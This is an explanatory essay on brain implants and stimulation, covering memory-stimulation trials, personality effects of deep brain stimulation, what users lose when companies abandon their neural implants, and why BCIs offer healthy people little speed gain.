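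Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, targeted the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, rather than the hippocampus. They asked 25 patients to study lists of 12 nouns, do some arithmetic and then recall the words. Using data from at least three sessions without stimulation, they trained software to recognize the brain activity that came before a word the patient would forget. In later sessions, the software triggered half a second of stimulation whenever it estimated the chance of recall at below 50%. Some patients received this stimulation in the lateral temporal cortex and others at a comparison site.

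Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex made patients 15% more likely to recall a word. Patients in that group remembered about 26% of the words in the earlier sessions, so a 15% relative increase would raise their recall to about 30%, or from 3.1 to 3.6 words on a list of 12. The effect narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance. The software was also unreliable at spotting lapses. Given one word that the patient went on to recall and one that the patient forgot, it rated the recalled word higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

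Larger samples have since given similar averages. The preprint *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues, 2026) analysed 50 patients, some of whom probably took part in the earlier work. Recall rose by 12.4% when stimulation followed the software's predictions and did not change reliably when it came at random. The effect varied widely between patients, and some got worse. Patients with poor memory gained 21.5%, while those with better memory gained 2.8%, which could easily be chance.

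Regression to the mean could explain part of that gap, since people who happen to do badly on one set of lists tend to do better on the next. But patients who received stimulation at random times showed no such pattern, and Roeder and colleagues found the same contrast with a different method. If the same holds for healthy people, this kind of stimulation would least help those whose memory already works well.

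None of these experiments shows a lasting change in anyone's ability to remember. Hampson and colleagues followed memories for 75 minutes, and Ezzyat and colleagues tested recall after each list. The pulses helped patients form particular memories while the equipment was running. It is still unknown whether months of such stimulation would improve the memory system, impair it or make it dependent on the device, because the electrodes were removed too soon to tell.

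A permanent memory implant would provide some evidence. Nia Therapeutics, which wants to sell one, has tested its device in three sheep and was planning regulatory submissions for a first human study in 2026. Its chief executive, Michael Kahana, is also a senior researcher on the papers by Ezzyat and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, so much of the evidence for this approach comes from people with a stake in it. Penn Today's *A ‘breakthrough’ to restore memory* (2026), from Kahana's university, describes the group as closer than ever to an AI-guided device for memory loss.

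### Does deep brain stimulation change who someone is?

People have lived with DBS for years, so researchers can learn more about mood and character from it than from a few sessions in an epilepsy ward. Patients sometimes welcome unintended changes. Stanford Medicine (2023) described a trial of DBS in five people who had trouble thinking and remembering years after a brain injury. One of them, Arata, can once again read a novel and remember it. She also says she no longer has "that quick temper". Stimulation may have calmed her directly, or she may have less to be frustrated about.

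Other patients have fared worse. In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease whose stimulator let him move but also made him manic. He behaved recklessly and ran up serious debts. A mood stabilizer did not help. When doctors adjusted the stimulator, his mood and judgement returned to normal, but he was bedridden again. With his judgement restored, he had to choose between the two states, and he decided to live in a psychiatric hospital, manic but able to move, rather than bedridden in a nursing home.

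Stimulation can also affect decisions without causing anything as dramatic as mania. In *Hold Your Horses*, Frank and colleagues (2007) asked Parkinson's patients to choose between options of similar value. People normally slow down for hard choices like these, but the patients did so only when their stimulators were off.

Self-estrangement is harder to measure. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease*, interviewed 29 patients before and after surgery. Most could move much better afterwards, but some felt they no longer recognized themselves, and many had trouble with their marriages or work.

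Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen think that philosophers and ethicists have made too much of cases like these. In *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* (2018), they reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found a growing theoretical literature that rested on very few first-hand studies, with many claims based on single cases. They still considered such changes a serious ethical concern and called for better ways to measure them.

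Even a well-documented change may have a cause other than stimulation. Parkinson's disease itself can produce depression and apathy. The dopamine drugs that treat it can lead to compulsive gambling, and doctors often cut the dose after surgery, which can leave a patient listless. A person who suddenly recovers from 15 years of disability may also quarrel with a spouse who had become their carer, whether or not stimulation affects their emotions.

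Comparisons can separate some of these causes. Frank and colleagues tested the same patients with stimulation on and off, so the disease can't explain the difference. In *Neuropsychological and Psychiatric Changes After Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, Witt and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 60 patients to DBS and 63 to the best available medication. Over six months, ten patients in the DBS group and eight in the medication group had severe psychiatric problems. A doctor who saw only the DBS patients might have blamed the stimulator for all ten cases, though the groups are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

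Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen are probably right that there is little evidence of DBS routinely turning people into someone else. There is good evidence, however, that stimulation can alter mood and decisions while it is on. The manic patient recovered when his doctors changed the settings, and Frank and colleagues' patients became cautious again when the current stopped. Neither change was functionally irreversible, although the manic patient's debts remained. It is much less clear whether decades of stimulation could leave a change that persists with the device off, partly because patients who depend on DBS can rarely go without it long enough for anyone to check.

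### Gaining one ability at another's expense

Witt and colleagues found that patients given deep brain stimulation lost some verbal fluency, the ability to produce words quickly on request, compared with patients on medication, but were less anxious. For someone with severe tremor, the treatment may be worth that loss.

Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013), in *The Mental Cost of Cognitive Enhancement*, observed a more direct trade-off in healthy adults without implants. Over six days, a small group of volunteers learned the values of made-up number symbols while a weak current passed through the scalp. Current over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, sped up learning, but the values then came to mind less automatically when the task didn't call for them. Current over the prefrontal cortex slowed learning, but people processed what they had learned more automatically.

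The sample was too small to be conclusive, and a weak current across the scalp reaches far more tissue than a fine electrode does. Still, a company that tested only learning speed would have reported a success and missed the loss. Memory studies have a similar gap. Ezzyat and colleagues measured how many words patients recalled, so their results would show a drop in recall but not an effect on attention, judgement or the ability to forget something trivial.

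Researchers don't yet know how common such trade-offs are. Some may come from a real limit, such as two skills competing for the same neurons, while others may disappear with more precisely targeted stimulation. If healthy people ever use implants for augmentation, the abilities most at risk may be ones that nobody thought to test.

### When a lasting change is a harm

Every skill a person learns changes the brain lastingly, so a lasting change can't be a harm in itself. Even a BCI that only reads neural signals can cause one. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) found that as animals learned to operate a prosthetic device with their neural signals, the brain activity controlling it settled into a stable pattern that resisted interference, much as happens when someone learns to ride a bicycle. Drugs can also have lasting effects,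 some unwelcome. For example, long-term use of antipsychotics can cause involuntary movements that continue after the patient stops taking the drugs.

The changes caused by stimulation may deserve special concern because they are harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues combined the location of the electrodes, the wiring around them, the timing of the pulses and each patient's baseline memory, and could account for only 27.5% of the variation in how much memory changed. Some of the rest is noise from a short memory test, but a surgeon still could not have told a particular patient with much confidence whether stimulation would help. Education is unpredictable as well, but a bad course rarely makes a student's memory worse. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation’s mnemonic effects*, which covers 47 patients, links larger memory gains to targets near white matter,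 the brain's long-distance wiring. Surgeons could use that link to choose better sites, which may narrow the difference between stimulation and education.

Consent doesn't neatly separate stimulation from education either. Children don't choose to go to school, whereas an adult would presumably sign a form before receiving an implant. But a student can question a lesson, ignore it or walk out, and a lesson works largely through how the student interprets it. Stimulation works without that interpretation. The macaques' motor cortex changed over two days while they ate, slept and moved about, and they had no way to notice. In this respect stimulation is closer to medicine than to teaching, because a drug also works without the user's understanding. Users could consent at the start to the risk of a change, but they might not notice the change in time to withdraw. The problem becomes much worse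 if someone else controls the settings.

The most difficult problem is that the person who judges the result may no longer be the person who agreed to it. Education raises this problem too. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some choices, such as having a child, change people's values so deeply that they can't properly assess the outcome beforehand. Parents who are glad they had a child are judging by values that parenthood helped to form, but most people don't see this as a reason to distrust every happy parent's judgment.

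With stimulation, though, the change may affect judgement directly. Arata is pleased that her temper has gone, and few people would disagree with her. A manic patient may be just as pleased with his mania, so a patient's satisfaction alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. Relatives aren't neutral judges either, since a husband or wife might prefer a more compliant partner. Leentjens and his colleagues could avoid this problem because their patient's mania was reversible. They could adjust the stimulator, wait for his judgement to return and ask him then.

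If a change outlasts the stimulation, doctors can no longer switch the device off and ask the patient in the earlier state of mind. They could still consult what the patient wrote before the operation, or compare the views of several people who knew the patient well. This loss is the best reason to treat functional irreversibility as a distinct harm, and it applies mainly to changes in mood, values and judgement. A lasting improvement in wrist strength, for example, would not affect the user's ability to decide whether it was worth having.

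Researchers could reduce this risk for healthy people by building the test into a trial from the start. They could record which changes the participant would reject, measure abilities that the device isn't meant to affect, and switch the stimulation off for several weeks before asking whether the participant wants to continue. A break that long can be cruel for someone with an illness like Parkinson's, but a healthy volunteer should tolerate it more easily, unless months of stimulation have already made the device hard to do without.

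## What users lose when a device is withdrawn

Users sometimes can't realistically give up a device even though it could be removed. This practical irreversibility can occur without scarring or stimulation. In the best-documented case, the implant only read brain activity.

### How dependence builds up

A user learns the device through practice, and calibration fits the decoder to that user's neurons. A rival company's implant would sit next to different neurons, so switching supplier would mean another operation and a new calibration. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, had an implant that forecast her seizures. "We were calibrated together," she told the New Yorker's reporter in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*

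Other people then come to rely on what the device lets the user do. Employers give the user work, and relatives get used to talking with the user, as happened with Casey Harrell, a man with ALS who uses a speech implant every day.

Usually only one company can supply an implant's parts and software. According to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*, Neuralink restored Noland Arbaugh's cursor control with an over-the-air software update after about 85% of his implant's threads had detached. The update spared him another operation, but no other company could have written it. Doctors depend on the manufacturer too. *How physician relationships with neurotechnology companies impact clinical practice*, an interview study, notes that many devices have no competing equivalent and that companies are the main source of technical help.

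Because of all this, the longer someone uses a device, the more they lose by stopping, even if the operation to remove it gets no riskier. Someone who stops in the first week loses little, but after five years the same person might lose a job and their only quick way of talking to a partner.

Withdrawal can also leave a patient worse off than before treatment. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access to Maintenance* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of obsessive-compulsive disorder and tremor in which symptoms returned when deep brain stimulation stopped, sometimes more severely than before it began. UNB's *NIH funding cuts threaten patients with experimental brain implants* reports that an experimental implant had relieved Carol Seeger's years of severe depression. When its battery died, her insurer refused to pay for a new one and the depression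 returned. Tu therefore counts the loss of a function that participants depend on as a safety outcome, alongside wounds and device faults.

### Three years with a seizure forecast

Leggett was one of 15 people in Melbourne who tested an implant made by the American company NeuroVista. Electrodes on the surface of the brain sent signals to a unit in the chest, software estimated the chance of a seizure, and a hand-held device showed the result as a coloured light. One warning gave her time to leave the hairdresser and get into bed at home.

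The last participant in NeuroVista's trial to give up her implant had it for about three years. In 2013 the company ran out of money, having spent $70 million on the technology and the trial, and her neurologist told her that the device would have to be removed. She and her husband offered to buy it and were ready to remortgage their house. In *The Trauma of Losing Your Own Identity Again*, Tubig and Gilbert (2023) explain that the couple were refused partly because nobody was left to adjust the settings or replace the batteries.

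*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews over six years with a woman whose neural implant was removed. With the implant she felt more capable and more like one continuous person, and after its removal she described lasting trauma. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook call hers the first reported case of its kind and think the removal may have infringed her rights.

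Some press accounts describe the removal as forced. Others point out that she consented, and that her doctors let her keep the device for as long as they could. Both are partly right. She could have refused, but a dead battery, a broken lead or an infection would then have left her with useless hardware in her head and no company to deal with it.

One person's interviews can't show how common such a reaction is. Her seizures also became unpredictable again, which would be distressing in itself, so it's hard to tell how much of her grief came from losing a part of herself and how much from losing the forecasts. Other participants felt differently about the same device. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, an earlier interview study of the trial, one participant said that "with this device I found myself", while another's experience was at the opposite end of the researchers' scale.

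### When the company goes and the implant stays

Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, which sends images from a camera on a pair of glasses to electrodes on the retina. Users see patches of light and dark. The implant stimulates nerve cells, though in the eye rather than the brain, and its users depended on one supplier, as Leggett did.

Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 and dismissed most of its staff in March 2020. The magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that more than 350 people had the company's implants. Terry Byland had tested its first model from 2004, received the second 11 years later and become a spokesman for the technology. The American radio programme Science Friday reported that he learned only secondhand that the company had abandoned the technology. An employee who had just lost her job told another user that his promised upgrades would not arrive.

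These implants stayed in place and kept working until something broke. A single broken wire could then end a user's artificial sight permanently. A dead implant may also interfere with MRI scans, and removing it may be painful or expensive.

Insurance typically covered at least 80% of the device fee for the Argus II implant, and one patient estimated the total cost of the device, surgery and rehabilitation at $497,000, according to an article passage that the forum user alyaza quoted. No similar arrangement existed to keep the devices running after the company stopped.

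Other makers of neural implants have failed too. The figures for the last three companies below come from Russo's *Help in a technological no-man's land*.

| Company | What the implant did | People who had it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroVista | Forecast seizures | 15 | Ran out of money in 2013 |
| Second Sight | Gave blind people patches of light | More than 350 | Stopped making the Argus II in 2019 |
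| Autonomic Technologies | Eased cluster headaches | More than 700 | Ran out of money in late 2019 |
| NeuroControl | Helped people with tetraplegia to grasp | 250 | Went out of business in 2001 |
| Nuvectra | Reduced chronic pain by stimulating the spinal cord | 3,000 | Went bankrupt |

Markus Möllmann-Bohle, an electrical engineer who uses the headache implant, has kept his device working with great effort. Most other users can't do that. A European doctor reported that patients had suffered devastating attacks because simple spare parts were unavailable, according to Neurotech Reports.

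Together, the five companies' devices were implanted in more than 4,300 people. Fewer than 200 people have received permanent BCIs for movement, according to Saver and Saver (2026), in *Neural Implants*. Most evidence about abandonment therefore comes from implants outside the brain. The commercial part of the problem should also apply to BCIs, because a bankrupt company can't supply spare parts, wherever in the body its electrodes are. But someone with a pain stimulator may not feel, as Leggett did, that the implant is part of them.

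### Synchron's pause

Synchron began an American trial of its second-generation device in spring 2026, with partner sites in Australia and Canada. The new version is fully wireless and has fewer electrodes than the first, which ten volunteers received. In November the company confirmed to Wired that it had paused the trial because of a performance problem in the lead, the cable that carries signals from the stent in a vein in the brain to the electronics in the chest.

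According to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), Synchron said that the stent was not at fault, that the company had found no safety problem and that it had stopped enrolment without an order from the FDA. A coordinator at one trial site also told Wired that safety wasn't the reason. The company is cutting jobs, shrinking its New York office and building a team in San Diego to improve the lead and implant and to develop a different device that goes "beyond the blood vessels". It plans to resume enrolment when the hardware is ready but has given no date.

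Some people already have the second-generation device. Synchron's published statements cover new volunteers but not whether existing participants can still use their implants, whether they will be offered a new lead, or who would pay for the operation. "No safety problem" doesn't answer these questions, because a harmless device can still fail to do what its user relies on.

The system could be hard to repair because Synchron designed it to stay in the body permanently, and a surgeon may not be able to remove the stent. Synchron had also believed that the lead solved the difficult problem of connecting the implant to the chest unit, according to the trade publication Medical Tubing + Extrusion.

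Synchron has not abandoned its trial participants. It raised $200 million in autumn 2025, is still working on the fault and may well look after them all. But they would be in a stronger position if they had received a written commitment about repairs before the lead failed.

### What a sponsor could owe its participants

*Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned*, by Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues, introduced the term "neuroabandonment" for the premature loss of a neural implant or its support. Deciding what counts as abandonment is harder. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that a group convened by the neurologist Michael Okun reviewed 734 articles and found only seven relevant to defining abandonment.

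Okun's group proposed that a company abandons patients if it neglects the basics of consent, fails to provide reasonable medical, technical or financial support during the device's labelled lifetime, or ignores urgent needs that affect safety or function. Whether a failed research trial counts as abandonment depends on the circumstances. The labelled lifetime gives companies a clear limit, but users need the device just as much after it ends.

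A sponsor's duty to pay for removal is the easiest to defend. Participants join an experiment partly for other people's benefit, and they shouldn't have to pay to have the device taken out. Yet most sponsors pay for neither removal nor a rechargeable battery, according to an article on brain-implant trials quoted in *The ethics of explantation*. Removal carries surgical risks, so a sponsor shouldn't treat it as the default. If a sponsor pays for removal but not upkeep, a participant with little money may have a working device taken out because removal is the only option anyone will fund.

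Maintenance covers check-ups, software and adjustments to the settings. The medical ethicist Joseph Fins argues that once the device is in place, investigators and sponsors become responsible for a participant's continuing care and its cost. International research guidelines also call for continued access to treatments that have clearly helped. One developer interviewed for *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* remembered the shock and loss of a man with tetraplegia who had to give up a brain-controlled exoskeleton after long training. Another developer thought companies in first trials deserved less blame because they repeatedly tell participants that they may not benefit.

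It is fair to warn participants that a device may not help them, but someone who accepts that risk hasn't necessarily thought about losing a device that does help. Even a participant who knows the device is temporary may not be ready to lose it. A man with quadriplegia whose BCI let him move his right arm again told Tubig and Gilbert's interviewer that he had always known it wouldn't be permanent, but still couldn't prepare for losing it. He thought the loss would be almost as traumatic as a new spinal injury for someone who had expected to keep the device.

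Cost is the more serious objection, because an open-ended duty could stop small companies from running trials at all. A rough calculation shows how the bill grows. Suppose upkeep costs $20,000 a year for each person and lasts 20 years. Both figures are invented. For NeuroVista's 15 participants, ignoring interest and inflation, the total would be

$$15 \times \$20{,}000 \times 20 = \$6\ \text{million},$$

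or about 9% of what the company spent. For 350 users the same sum comes to $140 million. A sponsor could plausibly set aside the smaller amount before a trial begins, in an escrow account that creditors can't reach if the company fails. Saver and Saver include escrowed funds among their recommendations. Once a device is on the market, the money would have to come from its price or from insurers.

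Replacement costs more than maintenance because it can involve another operation, and the old model may no longer exist. A sponsor that owes a participant working hardware might therefore have to offer the new version, which could need a different surgical site and is also unproven. A reasonable compromise would be to guarantee batteries and external parts for a stated number of years, and to let doctors and the participant decide together about anything that requires opening the skull. Paradromics plans to follow its first participant for six years, but its announcement of the implantation includes no promise of repairs after that.

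The right to keep a device is the least expensive one for a sponsor to honor, but it may also benefit the user least. Tubig and Gilbert argue that people have a strong moral claim to an implant that supports their identity or ability to act. According to *Consent in flux*, Cassinadri and Ienca go further and hold that removing a BCI against the user's wishes violates rights to mental integrity and psychological continuity, while Bublitz thinks existing rights can deal with many of the same concerns.

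Surgeons already need consent to operate, so a right to refuse removal would not have helped Leggett much. She needed batteries and someone who could program the device. A right to keep the device would become useful if a failing company also had to hand over its software and technical documents to a hospital or another firm. That could expose trade secrets and leave a new team responsible for a device it hadn't designed. Shared technical standards, which Kouvas and his colleagues support, would make the handover easier but might settle a young technology's design too early.

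### What the law requires

Foulkes and colleagues found that U.S. courts have so far refused to recognize a free-standing right to an experimental device after a trial, and usually reject claims against sponsors. In 2006, for example, a federal appeals court declined to make Amgen resume supplying an experimental Parkinson's drug to people who had pumps implanted to deliver it to their brains. U.S. research rules require consent forms to explain whether treatment or compensation will be available for injuries, but they don't require sponsors to maintain a working device.

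Funders, industry policies and ethics guidance increasingly call for a plan for what happens after a trial. But an American ethics board can approve a study without one, according to *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, and insurers can refuse to pay for a device's upkeep because its use is still experimental. Gabriel Lázaro-Muñoz, one of Foulkes's co-authors, led a project to bring together researchers, device makers and policymakers to work on the problem, but it stalled amid cuts to federal research funding.

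The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a trial plan to describe how the sponsor will follow up participants if the study stops early, and what care they will get afterwards if taking part makes it necessary. Since January 2025, a manufacturer has also had to give six months' notice, where possible, before it stops supplying a marketed device if the interruption could cause serious harm.

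Neither duty guarantees a working implant for life. The notice gives hospitals time to look for an alternative, but there may not be one, and a company that suddenly loses its investors may not last six months. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review, found growing recognition that existing laws may not cover the risks that removal poses to thinking and personality.

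### Pacemakers and phones lose support too

Saver and Saver accept that the abandonment of neural implants is a serious hazard, but they warn against "neuroexceptionalism", the habit of regulating a device more strictly because it involves the nervous system. Several of the problems also arise with other treatments, and singling out neural implants could discourage useful research.

A pacemaker's failure can kill, but any hospital with a cardiology service can provide technical support. People with experimental neural devices rely on a few specialized centres. This difference comes from the number of users and suppliers, not from anything unique to the brain. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, and several companies make them. If brain-computer interfaces become equally common, much of the supply problem could disappear.

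A BCI is harder to replace than ordinary software. Someone whose phone no longer gets updates can copy their contacts to another phone in an afternoon, without surgery, but a BCI user can't transfer years of practice or a personal decoder as easily. Standards for plugs and data would solve only part of this problem.

Losing a brain implant may differ from losing other devices mainly in its psychological effect, although people can also come to feel that a wheelchair or an artificial limb is part of them. The difference is one of degree, and a rule for support makes more sense if it is based on what a person would lose than on where the electrodes are. A headache patient who can no longer control severe pain may have a stronger claim to support than someone who used a brain-computer interface only for games.

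### Would healthy users be safer?

Extrapolating from patients suggests that healthy users would lose less in one important respect. If a memory implant failed, its user would go back to an ordinary memory, whereas a person with ALS who lost a speech implant might have no other quick way to speak. Healthy users also would not face the return of an underlying illness, although nobody knows whether stopping years of stimulation could cause a rebound in them. A large consumer market might also attract rival suppliers and independent repairers.

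People who lose a memory implant might find that their ordinary memory has weakened. People who follow satellite navigation everywhere get less practice at finding their way, and the same could happen to any ability that an implant takes over. Users might also have come to depend on the enhanced ability in their work or daily lives. A trader hired for how fast she could calculate with an implant could lose her job when it failed, even if her unaided arithmetic was as good as ever.

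Healthy users would probably also have weaker claims to support from others. Insurers that refuse to maintain an experimental treatment for depression are unlikely to pay for a device that speeds up memory, and the argument that a sponsor mustn't return a participant to severe illness would not apply to healthy users. A company might sell the device by subscription and end the service when it stopped being profitable. According to Neurotech Reports, one customer of eNeura, which sold a migraine treatment, complained that the device had stopped working before the subscription ran out.

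Even wealthy users could be vulnerable if they don't own every part of their device. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether a manufacturer should keep its intellectual property rights in a device that has become part of someone's body. Under ordinary software licences, a user might own the electrodes but not the decoder that makes them useful. The company could then raise its fee each year, and the user would have to weigh paying it against another brain operation and months of retraining.

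## How much a healthy person could gain

Nobody has shown that a brain implant makes a healthy person better at anything. Very few healthy people have had electrodes implanted in their brains. In 2014 Phil Kennedy, a healthy neurologist, paid a surgeon in Belize to implant some in the speech area of his cortex. He did it to get recordings for his research, not to gain a new ability. He couldn't speak for a while after the operation.

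Any estimate of the gain must therefore be extrapolated, mostly from patients. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, suggest that some patients already have a kind of enhancement, because they can control a device by thought alone and people without implants can't. That is true by their definition, but a healthy person can already control devices by mouse, keyboard or voice, and would gain from another way of doing so only if it were faster or worked where those don't.

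### Counting bits

Researchers measure the speed of a BCI in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to single it out.

For cursor tasks, Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, used what is now the standard formula:

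$$B = \frac{\log_2(N-1)\times\max(S-2E,\ 0)}{t}$$

Here $N$ is the number of targets on the screen, $S$ the number of selections, $E$ the number of wrong ones and $t$ the time in seconds. Each error counts twice because the user of a real keyboard would need another selection to delete it. The formula uses $N-1$ because one target would have to serve as the delete key.

The participants in that study picked squares from a six-by-six grid for two minutes at a time. Suppose one of them makes 100 selections and gets five wrong:

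$$B = \frac{\log_2(35)\times(100-10)}{120} \approx 5.13 \times 0.75 \approx 3.8\ \text{bits per second}$$

The fastest of the three real participants averaged 3.7. On a grid of 900 smaller squares, the same pace and error rate would score 7.4. The score depends on how precisely someone can aim as well as how fast they click, so scores from different grids aren't strictly comparable.

### Patients compared with ordinary speed

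Neuralink reports that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, and that several of its participants have reached that range. One of them, Nick, passed 10 in his first week, according to Tesla Mag. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) says several participants exceeded the range. All these figures come from the company and describe its fastest users.

The evidence on speech is better. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who used a speech and cursor implant at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. *Unprecedented brain implant allows paralyzed man to completely control his computer* (Dolan, 2026) identifies him as Casey Harrell. His carers spent about 20 minutes a day connecting the equipment. He could then use it alone for up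 to 19 hours, and he kept a full-time job.

Harrell averaged 56 words a minute across 183,060 sentences. He rated 53.3% of them as exactly right, corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% as mostly right. The remaining 8% or so were wrong. When he repeated sentences shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of the words right, so laboratory accuracy overstates how smoothly real conversation goes. However, he rated strictly and often ran several sentences together, which made a perfect score less likely.

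Implants can also turn attempted finger movements into typed text. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a man with a spinal cord injury who typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6% of them wrong. Neuralink claims up to 40 words a minute for a similar method.

| Task | Reported speed |
|---|---|
| Able-bodied person with a mouse, Neuralink's figure | 8 to 10 bits per second |
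| Neuralink's fastest participants with a cursor | 8 to 10 bits per second, one above 10 |
| Harrell with a cursor | 2.9 bits per second |
| Typing with attempted finger movements | 22 words a minute; up to 40 according to Neuralink |
| Harrell's speech implant at home | 56 words a minute |
| Ordinary conversation | About 160 words a minute |

The figure for conversation comes from *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023). Harrell's implant transformed his life, but it produces speech at only about a third of that speed. A person who can already speak would therefore lose about two-thirds of their speed by switching to it. A person who can use their hands would at best match their current speed with the brain-controlled cursor.

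Another obstacle is that these decoders pick up attempted movement, and a healthy person who attempts to say a word says it. To use the implant as an extra channel, they would have to learn to produce the signal while keeping still, or use it while their hands were busy. A surgeon, for example, might like to scroll through a scan without putting down an instrument, but a foot pedal or a voice command might work just as well.

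Developers expect much higher speeds. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute with its speech implant, and in October 2026 Musk wrote that its devices would overtake the fastest human speech and typing within a few years. He made a bolder forecast in 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*: 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) per second in five years. On the six-by-six grid, a megabit per second would mean about 195,000 correct selections every second. No one could make that many decisions, so most of the data would have to be something other than deliberate choices.

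Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second for the Connexus implant, on a benchmark the company introduced. That rate describes the device, which can transfer more information than its user can choose to send. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, separates three quantities that people often call bandwidth: how many signals the hardware can record, how much software can decode from them, and how much the person means to express. Recording more signals may do little to increase how much the person means to express.

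### What more electrodes would add

BrainGate's recordings give some idea of how much decoding improves with more electrodes. In *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants* (2025), the preprint of the longevity study later published in *Nature Medicine*, Hahn, Stein and colleagues measured how accurately a decoder could tell where someone wanted to move a cursor. They split each decoded movement into a part that pointed at the target (the signal) and a part that didn't (the noise), then divided the size of the signal by the size of the noise. Able-bodied people using a mouse scored 6.29, and a typical array scored about a third of that.

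The researchers then repeated the calculation with random subsets of the electrodes. The ratio, $Q$, rose roughly with the logarithm of their number, $n$:

$$Q(n) \approx a + b\log_2 n$$

The constant $a$ sets the starting level, and every doubling of the electrodes adds the same amount, $b$. Infobae reports the same pattern for the published version of the study. A Utah array has 96 electrodes and Neuralink's implant about 1,024. Going from one to the other takes

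$$\log_2\left(\frac{1{,}024}{96}\right) \approx 3.4\ \text{doublings},$$

and going on to 100,000 electrodes takes

$$\log_2\left(\frac{100{,}000}{1{,}024}\right) \approx 6.6\ \text{more}.$$

If each doubling of the electrode count added 0.5, an invented figure, a 96-electrode array starting at 2.1, a third of the mouse score, would reach 3.8 with 1,024 electrodes and 7.1 with 100,000. The first 928 extra electrodes would add 1.7, and the next 99,000 or so would add 3.3, which is about 55 times less per electrode. Neuralink's planned increase from 1,000 to 3,000 electrodes is only 1.6 doublings.

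These ratios compare signal with noise and don't measure bits per second. In Shannon's standard model of a noisy channel, the information in each signal rises with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio once the signal is strong, so doubling the ratio would not double the bits. A clearer signal might still let the user select targets sooner, but the BrainGate analysis can't show how much time that would save.

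For speech, Willett and colleagues found that doubling the number of electrodes multiplied the share of wrong words by 0.57. Their participant's decoder got 23.8% of words wrong with a large vocabulary, and three doublings would cut that to about 4.4% if the pattern held. But once nearly every word is right, extra electrodes can't make the decoder much more accurate, and the speaker still has to produce the words.

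Extrapolating to 100,000 electrodes is very uncertain. Hahn and colleagues tested subsets of 6 to 192 electrodes, a range of five doublings, and 100,000 is nine doublings beyond that. All the electrodes they used for decoding were in the hand area of motor cortex. Electrodes spread over other regions might pick up new information and perform better than the curve predicts, while electrodes crowded into the same patch might record mostly the same signals as their neighbours.

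Differences between people may matter more than the number of electrodes. When Hahn and colleagues extended the curves to 1,024 electrodes, they found that a few arrays would reach at least 70% of the score for a computer mouse. The weaker arrays would need many orders of magnitude more electrodes to match a mouse, and the researchers don't know why those arrays were weak.

Software also affects performance. Harrell's system, with 256 electrodes and a newer decoder, got fewer than 1% of words wrong in the copying task, far better than doubling the number of electrodes in Willett and colleagues' set-up would predict. *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, from the fan site ElonX, reports that Noland Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits per second when only about 15% of his electrodes were working. If that is right, he needed only roughly 150 electrodes to match the speed of a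 computer mouse, and something other than a shortage of electrodes kept him from going much faster.

### Is the bottleneck inside the brain?

A decoder can't transmit a choice before the user makes it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed how fast people make choices in typing, movement, perception and memory tasks, and found that the rate was usually around 10 bits per second.

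They counted only differences that change the outcome of the task. A fast typist who writes 120 words a minute produces about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Hitting a key harder adds nothing, because the text stays the same. Jiang gives the example of someone solving a Rubik's cube, who makes many fine finger adjustments with every turn but only has to choose a turn a few times a second.

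According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Zheng and Meister estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, 100 million times the rate of behaviour. They concluded that the brain is slow at turning this input into decisions. Tasks that rely on quite different senses and muscles run at similar speeds, which would be a strange coincidence if the hands or mouth were holding people back. If they are right, an implant that bypassed the fingers would speed up a step that was already fast enough. They joked that a Neuralink user with a huge number of electrodes might eventually communicate about as fast as someone on the phone.

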